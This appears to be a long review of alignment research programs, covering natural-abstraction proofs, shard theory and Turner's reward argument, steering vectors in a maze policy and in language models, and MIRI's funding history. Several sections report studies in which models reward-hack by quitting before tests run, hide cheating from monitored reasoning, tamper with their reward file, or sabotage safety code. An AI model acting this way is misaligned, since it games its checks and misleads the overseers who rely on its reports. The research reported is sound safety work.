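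In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample while working on a project for Dovetail. The replacement's error was more than ten times the original's, and further examples showed that the ratio had no upper limit. The proof had approximated the error by the first terms of a series, assuming that later terms would vanish as two probability distributions came closer together. But it also shrank the probabilities at the same rate, so the next term stayed large. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own calculations but took them for rounding errors. They soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

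About two weeks later, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a similar theorem using a different measure of error. Under this measure, each of the replacement's errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell acknowledged that the measure looked somewhat arbitrary and still needed a better justification.

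*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported that Harwood and Gillen were still trying to prove the original conjecture. Their searches had given some reason for hope, because the best deterministic latent they found never had more than about twice the error of the stochastic one. A new proof of the conjecture appeared in August 2026, a year after the invalid one.

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty, $500 for a proof that any two variables have a largest redundant summary, one that captures the information in every other redundant summary with only slightly more error. A reader later posted a counterexample in which X₁ is a random string of n bits and X₂ is a copy that is completely erased with a small probability ε. Each single bit is redundant with an error of at most ε, because X₂ lacks it only after an erasure. A summary that captures every bit has an error of about nε,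 since an erasure removes all n at once. A long enough string makes this error as large as you like, so no fixed limit on the extra error holds.

The translation theorem was unaffected, because its proof doesn't use the resampling theorem. But the episode supports what the 2023 reviewers had said about informal proofs. For about two months, the result that Wentworth and Lorell considered most important for their future work had an invalid proof, and outside researchers found the mistake. Wentworth and Lorell quickly admitted it in public, which is a good sign about how they work, but they did so only because someone else had checked the proof.

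### Wentworth's own experiments

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 grant was for tools to test it. By the end of 2022 there had been two main attempts. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth also looked for them in an image-generating network and reported that this worked quite well.

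That success was modest. Wentworth later explained that the network was a small one for handwritten digits, and that the aim was only to move some part of an image in some natural way.

Wentworth and Lorell attempted a more demanding test in late 2023 and early 2024, when they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They hoped that changing a natural latent inside an image-generating network would change something a person would recognise, such as the position of one person's head. The editor did not work very well. It was about as successful as the work on handwritten digits, and they learned little about the theory from the failure. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow, also without a notable result.

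These failures are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell deliberately tried the quickest method at every step, so the editor could have failed even if the theory was right. But the failures mean that the theory has not yet helped anyone find something in a network that other methods would have missed.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Other researchers have gathered much more evidence on whether networks converge, and it is mixed. According to the 2023 review, image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. The chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use. Fruit flies, pigeons and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to lines at a particular angle.

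By contrast, researchers who compared image networks in 2014 found that some features appeared in only one of them. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored about 84% on ordinary test questions, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a problem from algebra. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

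The best-known recent argument for convergence is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as AI models improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then measured how often the items closest to each other in one model were also closest in the other. More capable language models matched the vision models better, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

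In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matching examples. In the best cases, the similarity between the translation and the correct code was 0.92, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The method could work only if the two models arranged texts in much the same way, so its success is stronger evidence of similar arrangements than a similarity score alone. This evidence covers only models that learned from human writing.

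A 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues weakened part of the case by showing that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall structure of representations disappeared. Different models still represented the same items as close neighbours, but the distances between those items differed.

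### Whether these results test the theory

Convergence between networks supports the claim that many kinds of mind learn similar summaries. It is much weaker evidence for Wentworth's explanation that they do so because the summaries are natural latents. Networks could also converge because they have similar designs or learn from similar data. Captions and web text are full of human concepts, so two models could learn the same categories from people without discovering them independently in the world. Wentworth therefore prefers to study image networks, whose data are closer to the physical world.

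A direct test would start with the data rather than the network. Researchers would pick two parts of many images, find the variables that come closest to meeting both conditions, and record the errors in bits. They would then check whether networks of different designs represent those variables more often than others that are equally useful for the training task. If not, that would count against the theory, even if the networks all represented the same variables. The work on convergence did not include this step, so its results resemble what the theory predicts but do not directly test it.

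The *Natural Abstractions* entry in Arb Research's survey gives the program too much credit by listing the platonic representation paper among its outputs, since none of the paper's authors are among the researchers the entry names. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence that concepts converge in practice, and present their theorems as a step towards explaining why.

### Wentworth's assessments of progress

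Wentworth has published an assessment of the work near the end of most years. In 2022 he reported that theory was moving considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower, and warned that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality. Around that time he described the core theory as "80% nailed down", which the 2023 reviewers disputed.

In the 2024 assessment, Wentworth was gloomier about alignment as a whole. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a shared framework, and put the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI below 50%. He and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people, but they estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be on track.

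By the end of 2025, Wentworth described natural latents as a "major foothold" and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but he did not know what the next would look like. The theory could show what information a good summary contains, but not how a mind should represent that information or what laws connect one summary to another, as the gas laws connect pressure and temperature. It also did not explain how patterns in the world come to be represented inside a network, a question Wentworth called "wide open".

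One reader, who admitted to not following the work closely since 2024, saw little progress relative to Wentworth's own estimate of how much time was left. The reader also thought Wentworth had built a general theory from too few examples, and had treated an individual object, such as a particular tree, as the same sort of thing as the category of trees.

The theory improved between 2022 and 2025, gaining theorems that tolerate error and a precise account of translation. But Wentworth now thought more work remained than he had before, including the question of how minds represent abstractions, which the reviewers had raised in 2023. His later view of how much was missing is closer to theirs than to his own earlier estimate of 80%.

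## Shard theory: predictions and experiments

Shard theory is about what training makes a network try to do with the concepts it learns, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts those are. Shard theory's supporters began testing it on a trained network within about a year of proposing it, and their methods have since become much more widely used than the theory.

### How rewards would build a shard

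CHAI traces the theory to two ideas from neuroscience, reinforcement learning and predictive processing. Predictive processing is the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next.

Suppose a baby drinks juice from a bottle and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the mental steps that came just before, such as noticing the bottle and reaching for it. The baby becomes more likely to repeat those steps when a similar bottle is on the table, but not at bath time. This tendency is the start of a juice shard. As the baby learns to predict the world, it forms a concept of juice. The shard comes to depend on that concept, so the baby wants juice rather than the reward signal.

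Other experiences create other shards, such as ones for playing or being near adults, and shards compete when several are active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. The juice shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind, because doing so led to juice in the past. A shard can also keep its rivals inactive. Someone who cares about health might walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop, so the desire for sweets never arises or grows stronger. Pope and Turner therefore expect the more strategic shards to gain influence over time.

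In artificial agents, the strengthening step has an exact form. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, after each action:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The reward sets only the size of the change, so a reward of 10 moves the network ten times as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

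The rest of the theory is much less exact. It has no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network, and no rule for how shards' bids combine. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also objected that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to explain if values come from each person's history of rewards. That objection matters less for AI systems, which do not inherit values through genes.

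### Turner's argument about reward

Some alignment researchers used to argue that a reinforcement-learning agent would want reward more or less by definition, and that a capable one would therefore seize control of whatever supplies it. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against this in roughly four steps:

1. Reward acts on an agent by changing its network, as in the formula above. Nothing in the formula gives the agent a goal of obtaining reward.
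2. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is mostly processing the rubbish and the bin.
3. Early in training, the robot knows nothing about reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By the time the robot discovers that a button controls its reward, it already cares about rubbish.
4. A robot that cares about rubbish and understands the button can foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button instead. Less rubbish would then reach the bin, so it has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid trying an addictive drug.

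Turner concluded that agents trained in this way will mainly care about the things that used to lead to reward. He limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a separate model of the world.

Turner rejected the obvious objection that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward and so should select agents that want it. He answered that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and most people want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training room is the only red object, training favours an attraction to red objects just as much as a desire for reward.

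Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy in 2016, made the strongest objection in the discussion of the essay. He argued that reward never perfectly matches the intended task, so an agent that works out what will earn reward should earn more than one that tries to complete the task. Suppose raters reward 95% of the rooms that a robot really cleans, but every room that looks clean on camera. A robot that tries to clean rooms earns an average of 0.95 per room, while one that tries to make them look clean on camera earns 1. Training therefore favors the second robot, without either robot first having to find a reward button.

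Turner replied that an agent learns only from what it tries. His example was an agent that has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point each and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze, and training will never strengthen a taste for blueberries. A critic pointed out that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the 100 points, and would go in. Each assumed an answer to the disputed question of whether the agent chooses by predicted reward or by the tastes it already has. The example also doesn't answer Christiano, because the robot that cleans for the camera comes across the extra reward in its ordinary work.

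*When is reward ever the optimization target* takes up the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. If the left of two levers pays 1 point and the right pays nothing, a network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the payouts. A network trained by the same method that remembers its recent rewards can switch levers after about five failures, without further training. This shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that follows reward even when its source changes. However, that network receives its past rewards as an input, whereas a language model usually does not receive its score while it works.

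The argument therefore refutes the claim that agents want reward by definition, but it does not show that they will want something else. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made nearly the same point when he suggested changing "won't" to "won't necessarily". A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective, thought the paper had already made the basic point. Turner replied that it still described reward functions as objectives.

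### Where the predictions differ

The table compares shard theory with the view that training gives an agent a single goal.

| Situation | Single goal | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| The object that earned reward is in an unfamiliar place | The agent pursues the same goal everywhere | The agent's goal depends on how closely the situation resembles its training |
| Two objects are the same number of steps away, but one looks closer | Appearance makes no difference | The one that looks closer attracts the agent more |
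| Researchers weaken one motivation inside the network | The agent loses direction | Another motivation takes over |
| The agent can get reward without doing the task | It takes the reward, if reward is its goal | It usually does the task |
| Two agents earn the same rewards by different reasoning | They end up with the same goal | They can end up with different motivations |

These predictions are informal. Without a definition of a shard, a supporter could describe almost any inconsistent behaviour as a conflict between shards, and a defender of the single-goal view could usually explain it by making the goal more complicated. Turner's team partly guarded against this by recording individual predictions before its experiments.

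### The maze experiments

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Each of the 15 networks had 3.5 million parameters and was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, earning 10 points whenever the mouse reached the cheese. The networks differed in where the cheese could appear during training. The paper mostly studies the one trained with cheese only in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

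When the cheese could be anywhere, this network took the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. The team collected 5,239 runs in which the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time: the distance from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path.

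The straight-line distance is the most interesting of these. Cheese that looked closer attracted the mouse more, even after the team allowed for the length of the path, whereas a mouse that only wanted to collect its reward quickly would care about the number of steps. Testing for this effect was the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began.

The team's first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth distance, from the fork to the corner. The team expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the fork was far from the corner, because the situation would look less like training. With the other distances held fixed, the mouse instead chose the cheese more often, and the team could not explain why. The team had also expected the mouse to have two goals, cheese and corner, and for some time dismissed mazes in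 which it headed for neither as exceptions.

### Editing the mouse's goal

The team then looked inside the network, which produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers about halfway through its calculation. In 11 of the grids, high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was.

To check what these grids did, the team replaced their values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not. The grids therefore carry information about the cheese's position, and a little about something else.

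Raising a single number in one grid to 5.5 often drew the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese, but it fell far short of full control. Mini and colleagues scored each target square by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the mouse takes the right step at each point on the direct route. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the mean score was 0.647 for editing one grid and 0.695 for editing all 11. At 0.647, a mouse ten steps from its target would have about a 1% chance of getting there without a wrong or wasted step, though it might still arrive later. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways to track it.

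In its other method, which required no search for special grids, the team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and recorded the 32,768 numbers each time. Subtracting the second list from the first, number by number, gave the "cheese vector". The team calculated this vector once, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted it from the network's numbers at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect.

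Turner made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version whose path extended further into the top-right corner. Adding it attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The team could also use both vectors at once to weaken one tendency and strengthen another.

### Other explanations for the maze results

The experiments are good evidence that this network did not have one simple goal, but weaker evidence for shard theory, because other accounts predict much of the same behaviour.

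Langosco and colleagues had already shown that the network often went for the corner, and called this goal misgeneralisation. During training, going to the corner and going to the cheese were nearly the same thing, so training did not separate the two goals. One reader predicted that a small change in the training mazes would produce a mouse that always went for the cheese. Turner expected many small changes to leave the mixture of goals in place. Networks trained with cheese across a much larger area reached it almost every time, although Turner found a few failures even with a 15 × 15 block. If varied training removes most of the competing goals, a system trained on thousands of different tasks may have fewer of them.

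The effect of visual closeness could also come from the network's design. In a convolutional network like this one, information spreads only a short distance across the image at each layer, so nearby cheese can affect more of the calculation than distant cheese. An agent of a different design might not show the effect, which would weaken some supporters' claim that motivations depend much more on an agent's experience than on its design.

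Another reader asked why the 11 grids should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when they might only record its belief about where the cheese is. A mouse with a single goal would also change direction if someone changed its beliefs. The cheese vector fits this reading, because it usually failed in a new maze unless the cheese was in the same place or nearby. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. Turner replied that a motivation to seek cheese is the part of the network that draws the mouse towards wherever the cheese seems to be, so changing the target changes the motivation. That definition is reasonable, but a single-goal agent also meets it, so the edit isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

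Despite these doubts, shard theory made a correct prediction about straight-line distance that a simple reward-seeking account did not. It also helped the researchers choose their experiments, and Turner later said he would not have tried the project without the theory.

### From mazes to language models

In their first report, Turner and his team conjectured that the same method would work on language models, using the difference between a "nice" prompt and a "not nice" one. In January 2023, Turner gave a 60% chance that this could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later.

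*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) turned the idea into a simple procedure, using

h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

where h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, h₊ and h₋ are the lists for the two prompts, and c sets the strength. In GPT-2-XL, an early language model, each list has 1,600 numbers for each piece of text. The method worked best in the middle layers. A vector for weddings, for example, made the model turn unrelated sentences towards weddings.

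Later versions used more examples. The prize-winning *Steering Llama 2* averaged the difference in the model's activity over many pairs of answers, in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other did not. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averaged the model's activity over a set of texts with the desired property, then subtracted its average activity over ordinary training text.

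Independent tests found limits to steering vectors. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues showed that a vector's effect varies greatly between inputs, and that for some behaviours it has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of controlling two of Google's Gemma models and found that asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than every steering method they tried. Turner had by then joined Google DeepMind, where his team's vectors raised an early Gemini 1.5 model's score on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%. On an updated version of the model, however, the vectors also failed to beat better prompts, and the team ended the project.

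Steering is most useful where a prompt would not work. In 2025 Anthropic used it to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, to see whether the model's good behaviour depended on that recognition. Some of the steering vectors increased its misbehaviour. A prompt such as "this is not a test" would probably not have had the same effect. Research on the method has continued, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites Turner's method along with later work on following instructions, combining several behaviours and limiting side effects.

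### Does steering confirm the theory?

Steering works because adding a fixed list of numbers to a network's activations can change one feature of the output and leave most others alone. The feature can be a topic such as weddings or a fact such as a country's capital, neither of which is a motivation. Steering could work in a network with many shards, one goal or no goals. Its success is therefore almost no evidence for shard theory, and is better described as a by-product of funding the people who worked on the theory.

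The field would probably have arrived at much the same steering methods without Turner's team, though perhaps later and with less attention to safety. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, and work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired the cheese vector. In mid-2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a separate way to make a model more truthful by shifting its internal activity.

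In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model steered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. Turner then wrote that he had been "extremely prescient" about the technique and that people gave the maze and GPT-2 papers too little credit. The dated forecasts partly support the first claim. He saw the technique's potential early and on little evidence, but a 60% forecast is not a very confident one.

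### Language models that exploit their rewards

By 2025 companies were training language models with reinforcement learning on a large scale, and the models often cheated, which is called reward hacking. In a study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model that had to write working code sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, then made the program quit before the tests could run. Many people took reward hacking as proof that Turner had been wrong.

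Turner answered that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the test, such as writing the expected answers into the code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates the score. Turner argued that nearly all known cases were specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

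This is a fair reading of the essay, but it makes the essay less relevant to safety. A model that cheats on tests is dangerous whether its goal is reward or only passing the tests. The line between those goals is also unclear. One model that was asked to make a program faster changed the timer instead, and how Turner's distinction applies to that case depends on whether the timer counts as part of the task or part of the reward. Some researchers prefer a middle position, that the goal of these models is to have "solved the task" in whatever sense the grader will accept.

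An Anthropic study from 2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested reward optimisation more directly. It trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly sophisticated ways, starting with flattery, then gave it access to a file that set its own reward. In about 33,000 trials, the model changed the file less than once per 500 trials. Turner counts this in his favour, because a model that mainly wanted reward should have changed it much more often. But a comparison model not trained on the exploitable tasks never changed the file in 100,000 trials, so learning to cheat made tampering slightly more likely, as the other side would expect.

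A model's written reasoning does not settle whether reward is its real aim. A mention of getting a high reward may be loose wording, an imitation of what people write about AI, a reference to reward as a means to something else, or an accurate statement of the model's aim. Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

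*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) states the opposing view: "The policy is maximizing reward, as we are training it to do". On this account, the behaviour developers want is like a ball resting in a shallow dip, with deeper dips nearby. Better graders and monitors raise the sides of the shallow dip but do not remove the deeper ones. As in Turner's argument, training can stop short of the strategy with the highest reward. The two views differ on how long an increasingly capable system will stay there.

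### When the reasons behind an answer matter

The best recent evidence for Turner's side comes from experiments in which models give similar answers for different reasons. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues gave a model coding problems and an instruction that encouraged cheating. They threw away every solution that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, without the instruction. The model then cheated more often than before. This should not have happened if only rewarded behaviour mattered. The likely explanation is that the model had still considered cheating in its reasoning for the honest solutions, and that training strengthened this reasoning along with the answers.

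Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author of the maze paper, and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result that year. They let a model learn to exploit flaws in its coding tasks, and its behaviour also became worse in unrelated situations, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the training instructions said that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The model earned its rewards by the same kind of cheating in both cases, so reward alone does not easily explain the difference. The difference makes sense if training strengthens the model's reasons for acting, because a model with permission does not have to see itself as a cheat.

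The spread of the misbehaviour is harder for shard theory to explain. In another 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. A theory that ties motivations to contexts would more naturally predict misbehaviour confined to code. Many researchers think the model had already learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and that the training strengthened the whole character. As in Anthropic's experiment, the reason for the behaviour mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, the model's other answers stayed normal.

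Shard theory can accommodate this by treating the character as a shard that many contexts activate, but the theory did not predict it. In 2022 Turner was mostly thinking about robots that learn from scratch, and he noted that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model.

### What the authors and critics say now

Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that reward functions do not usually represent goals. But he is now less sure that trained systems will not come to seek reward. He has withdrawn the third step of his argument, because a language model is trained on text about reward long before it receives any, and later training can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He also worries that models may seek reward because so much human writing describes clever AI systems as doing so.

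He has, however, made a falsifiable prediction. He expects that ordinary reinforcement learning, without special instructions or examples, will not produce a system that tries to influence its reward signal and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. "Reliably" means more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

Critics disagree about shard theory. An early, mostly friendly critic said the idea that agents maximise reward is like Newton's physics, wrong in detail but good enough for most purposes. The same critic asked shard theorists for a precise definition, which researchers who returned to the maze network in 2024 still described as an open problem. A harsher critic calls the essay on reward harmful because readers apply it to language models and people, which the original argument did not cover. An admirer ranked the essay among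 the best posts of its year for showing that the link between training on reward and wanting reward needs an argument.

Soares objected to Turner's plan for using the theory, which was to train an AI that cares about diamonds by rewarding it for finding them. He thought this would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds but is not very intelligent. Making it intelligent would take training on many other problems, and the rewards for solving them would create motivations that have little to do with diamonds.

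Other critics say the theory neglects the most important question, which is how a set of shards turns into a single rational agent. Turner says he did write about this but "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. Some readers had told him that everyone already knew the theory, while others did not seem to understand it, and he decided to run experiments instead.

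## Later verdicts from MIRI, grant evaluators and the wider field

### The secret program that failed

In 2017 MIRI began what became its largest research program, separate from agent foundations. Companies train AI systems by gradient descent, which changes a network's numbers in small steps until its outputs score well, so nobody designs the resulting reasoning. MIRI hoped instead to build AI from parts whose reasoning people could follow from the start.

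In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's judgment that this project had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. One reason was that he thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon others might build AI as capable as people. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to new experiments.

MIRI's staff corrected readers who took this as a verdict on agent foundations. In the same announcement, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. It also reported that the *Journal of Applied Logics* had published a revised version of Kosoy's paper on optimal estimators, a subject that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

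Soares did not know whether the 2017 program had failed because the team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. A funder would learn something different from each explanation. If the theory was wrong, expert reviewers might have caught the mistake in 2017. If the theory was right and the team carried it out badly, reviewers would have approved the project, and the mistake was to trust the team. Outsiders can't tell which happened because MIRI kept most of the research private.

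MIRI feared that its results could help others build dangerous AI sooner, so it published only some of its work and warned that this was not representative of the rest. A reviewer who read every MIRI paper from those years would have missed the main project. Donors had to either trust MIRI or stop giving. Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed the whole field every year, had given to MIRI for many years and stopped in 2018 because of the secrecy. Open Philanthropy kept giving during this period. Its 2019 and 2020 grants make up $10.4 million of the $14.6 million in its four general grants to MIRI. In 2020 it supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI had received by December.

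Secrecy may also have harmed the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) recalled an assumption at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, though it was never clear to him what. He thought that private research moves significantly more slowly because it gets less feedback, and noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. His view fits the case of Wentworth and Lorell's proof, where Gillen and Harwood could find the flaw only because the proof was public.

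### Too little time for agent foundations

MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale after 2020. In early 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings about AI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away.

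That June, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. It decided against both but praised the team's "stellar work".

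A funder can become less hopeful about a program because time seems short, without thinking less of the research. Suppose a program needs 15 more years and has a 40% chance of success if it gets them. A funder who thinks there is a 60% chance that superhuman AI is at least 15 years away would give the program a 24% chance of succeeding in time. If the funder changes only the 60% estimate, lowering it to 20%, the program's chance falls to 8%.

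MIRI's decision depended on the research's progress as well as the time available. The example's 15-year figure is itself a judgment of how fast the research is going, and ten years of agent foundations had produced good theorems without getting visibly closer to a method for building safe AI. MIRI also kept funding some other alignment research. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a worldwide halt to advanced AI would drop research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed.

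One MIRI staff member went on record against the new strategy. They argued that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and that its experience with agent foundations could help develop safety standards for regulators.

The 2024 decision resembles the advice Open Philanthropy received in 2016, when its advisors said the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's leaders came to expect transformative AI within about that time or sooner, and then they too stopped paying for the work. This supports the advisors' judgment that the agenda depended heavily on having a lot of time. It does not show that funding the agenda was a mistake in 2016, when a longer timetable was still a reasonable guess.

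### Where the researchers went

Demski had been out of a job for just over a month when he wrote about leaving. Discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year, and he had not found funding. He set up a page on Patreon, a site where supporters make regular payments. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary.

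Hubinger wanted proven alignment researchers to have a kind of tenure, but Demski's job at MIRI was secure only as long as its leaders believed in his field. When the job ended, several people inside and outside MIRI still had confidence in him and advised him to continue the same research.

He planned to work mainly on "tiling", which concerns when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. Fallenstein and Kumar had studied one version of this problem. Demski asks more broadly when one mind can trust another at least as intelligent as itself. People face that question too if they have to rely on an AI whose actions they can't predict in detail.

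In 2026 much of the team reunited at Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as the other members. They are working on how minds form concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen does not think MIRI's leaders were wrong about time, and writes that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon and that slowing the race towards it is generally more important than technical research.

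Resolution's founders would let AI do much of the work, which might solve the problem of time. Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, points to recent mathematical results by AI models, including one that disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. It also argues that theory suits automated research because a proof gives people another way to tell real progress from apparent progress. In the example above, a program that needed three years instead of 15 would have a much better chance of finishing in time.

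Agent foundations may gain less from the use of AI than other theory. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers about what to prove. Much of agent foundations is a search for definitions. With Cartesian frames, for example, thinking of the tables was harder than proving things about them. Gillen says AI is worth trying but does not know how much it will help.

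The new team's employer, Resolution, is well funded. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the only funder so far. Its full commitment is about 11 times what it gave MIRI in the four general grants, and it confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016, Daniel Dewey alone spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda before MIRI received a $500,000 grant.

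Resolution raised the grant money for many kinds of research, including ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and mathematics that describes how neural networks learn. Agent foundations is one item under game theory in its launch plans, so the grant is not a new verdict on it. Resolution does, however, rely heavily on judging people. It gives its research directors substantial freedom over what their teams study, to keep the focus and strong leadership that it thinks make small teams succeed.

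Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is much smaller. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The proposal raised nothing. This is weak evidence about the agenda, since donors need no reason to pass over a proposal, but it suggests that Kosoy's earlier grants had not made the program easy to fund.

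### What MIRI tells its donors now

MIRI is now mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. Its June update, *Announcing* (2026), covers media appearances, articles on AI policy and six papers by its governance team for a workshop at a machine learning conference. MIRI still funds a small amount of technical alignment research.

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million. One reader asked for a list of past projects with their costs, which of them had succeeded, and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee answered that the organisation wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. The employee added that donors who preferred to buy "a specific known product" should give less to MIRI.

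This is an unusually direct request for trust. In the employee's personal opinion, agent foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time", because the team did good research and many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a later research push had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. That position is coherent, since a good bet can lose, but a donor who accepts it cannot tell a run of good bets that lost from a run of bad ones unless MIRI also explains why each looked promising when it was made.

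### Scoring grants in bulk

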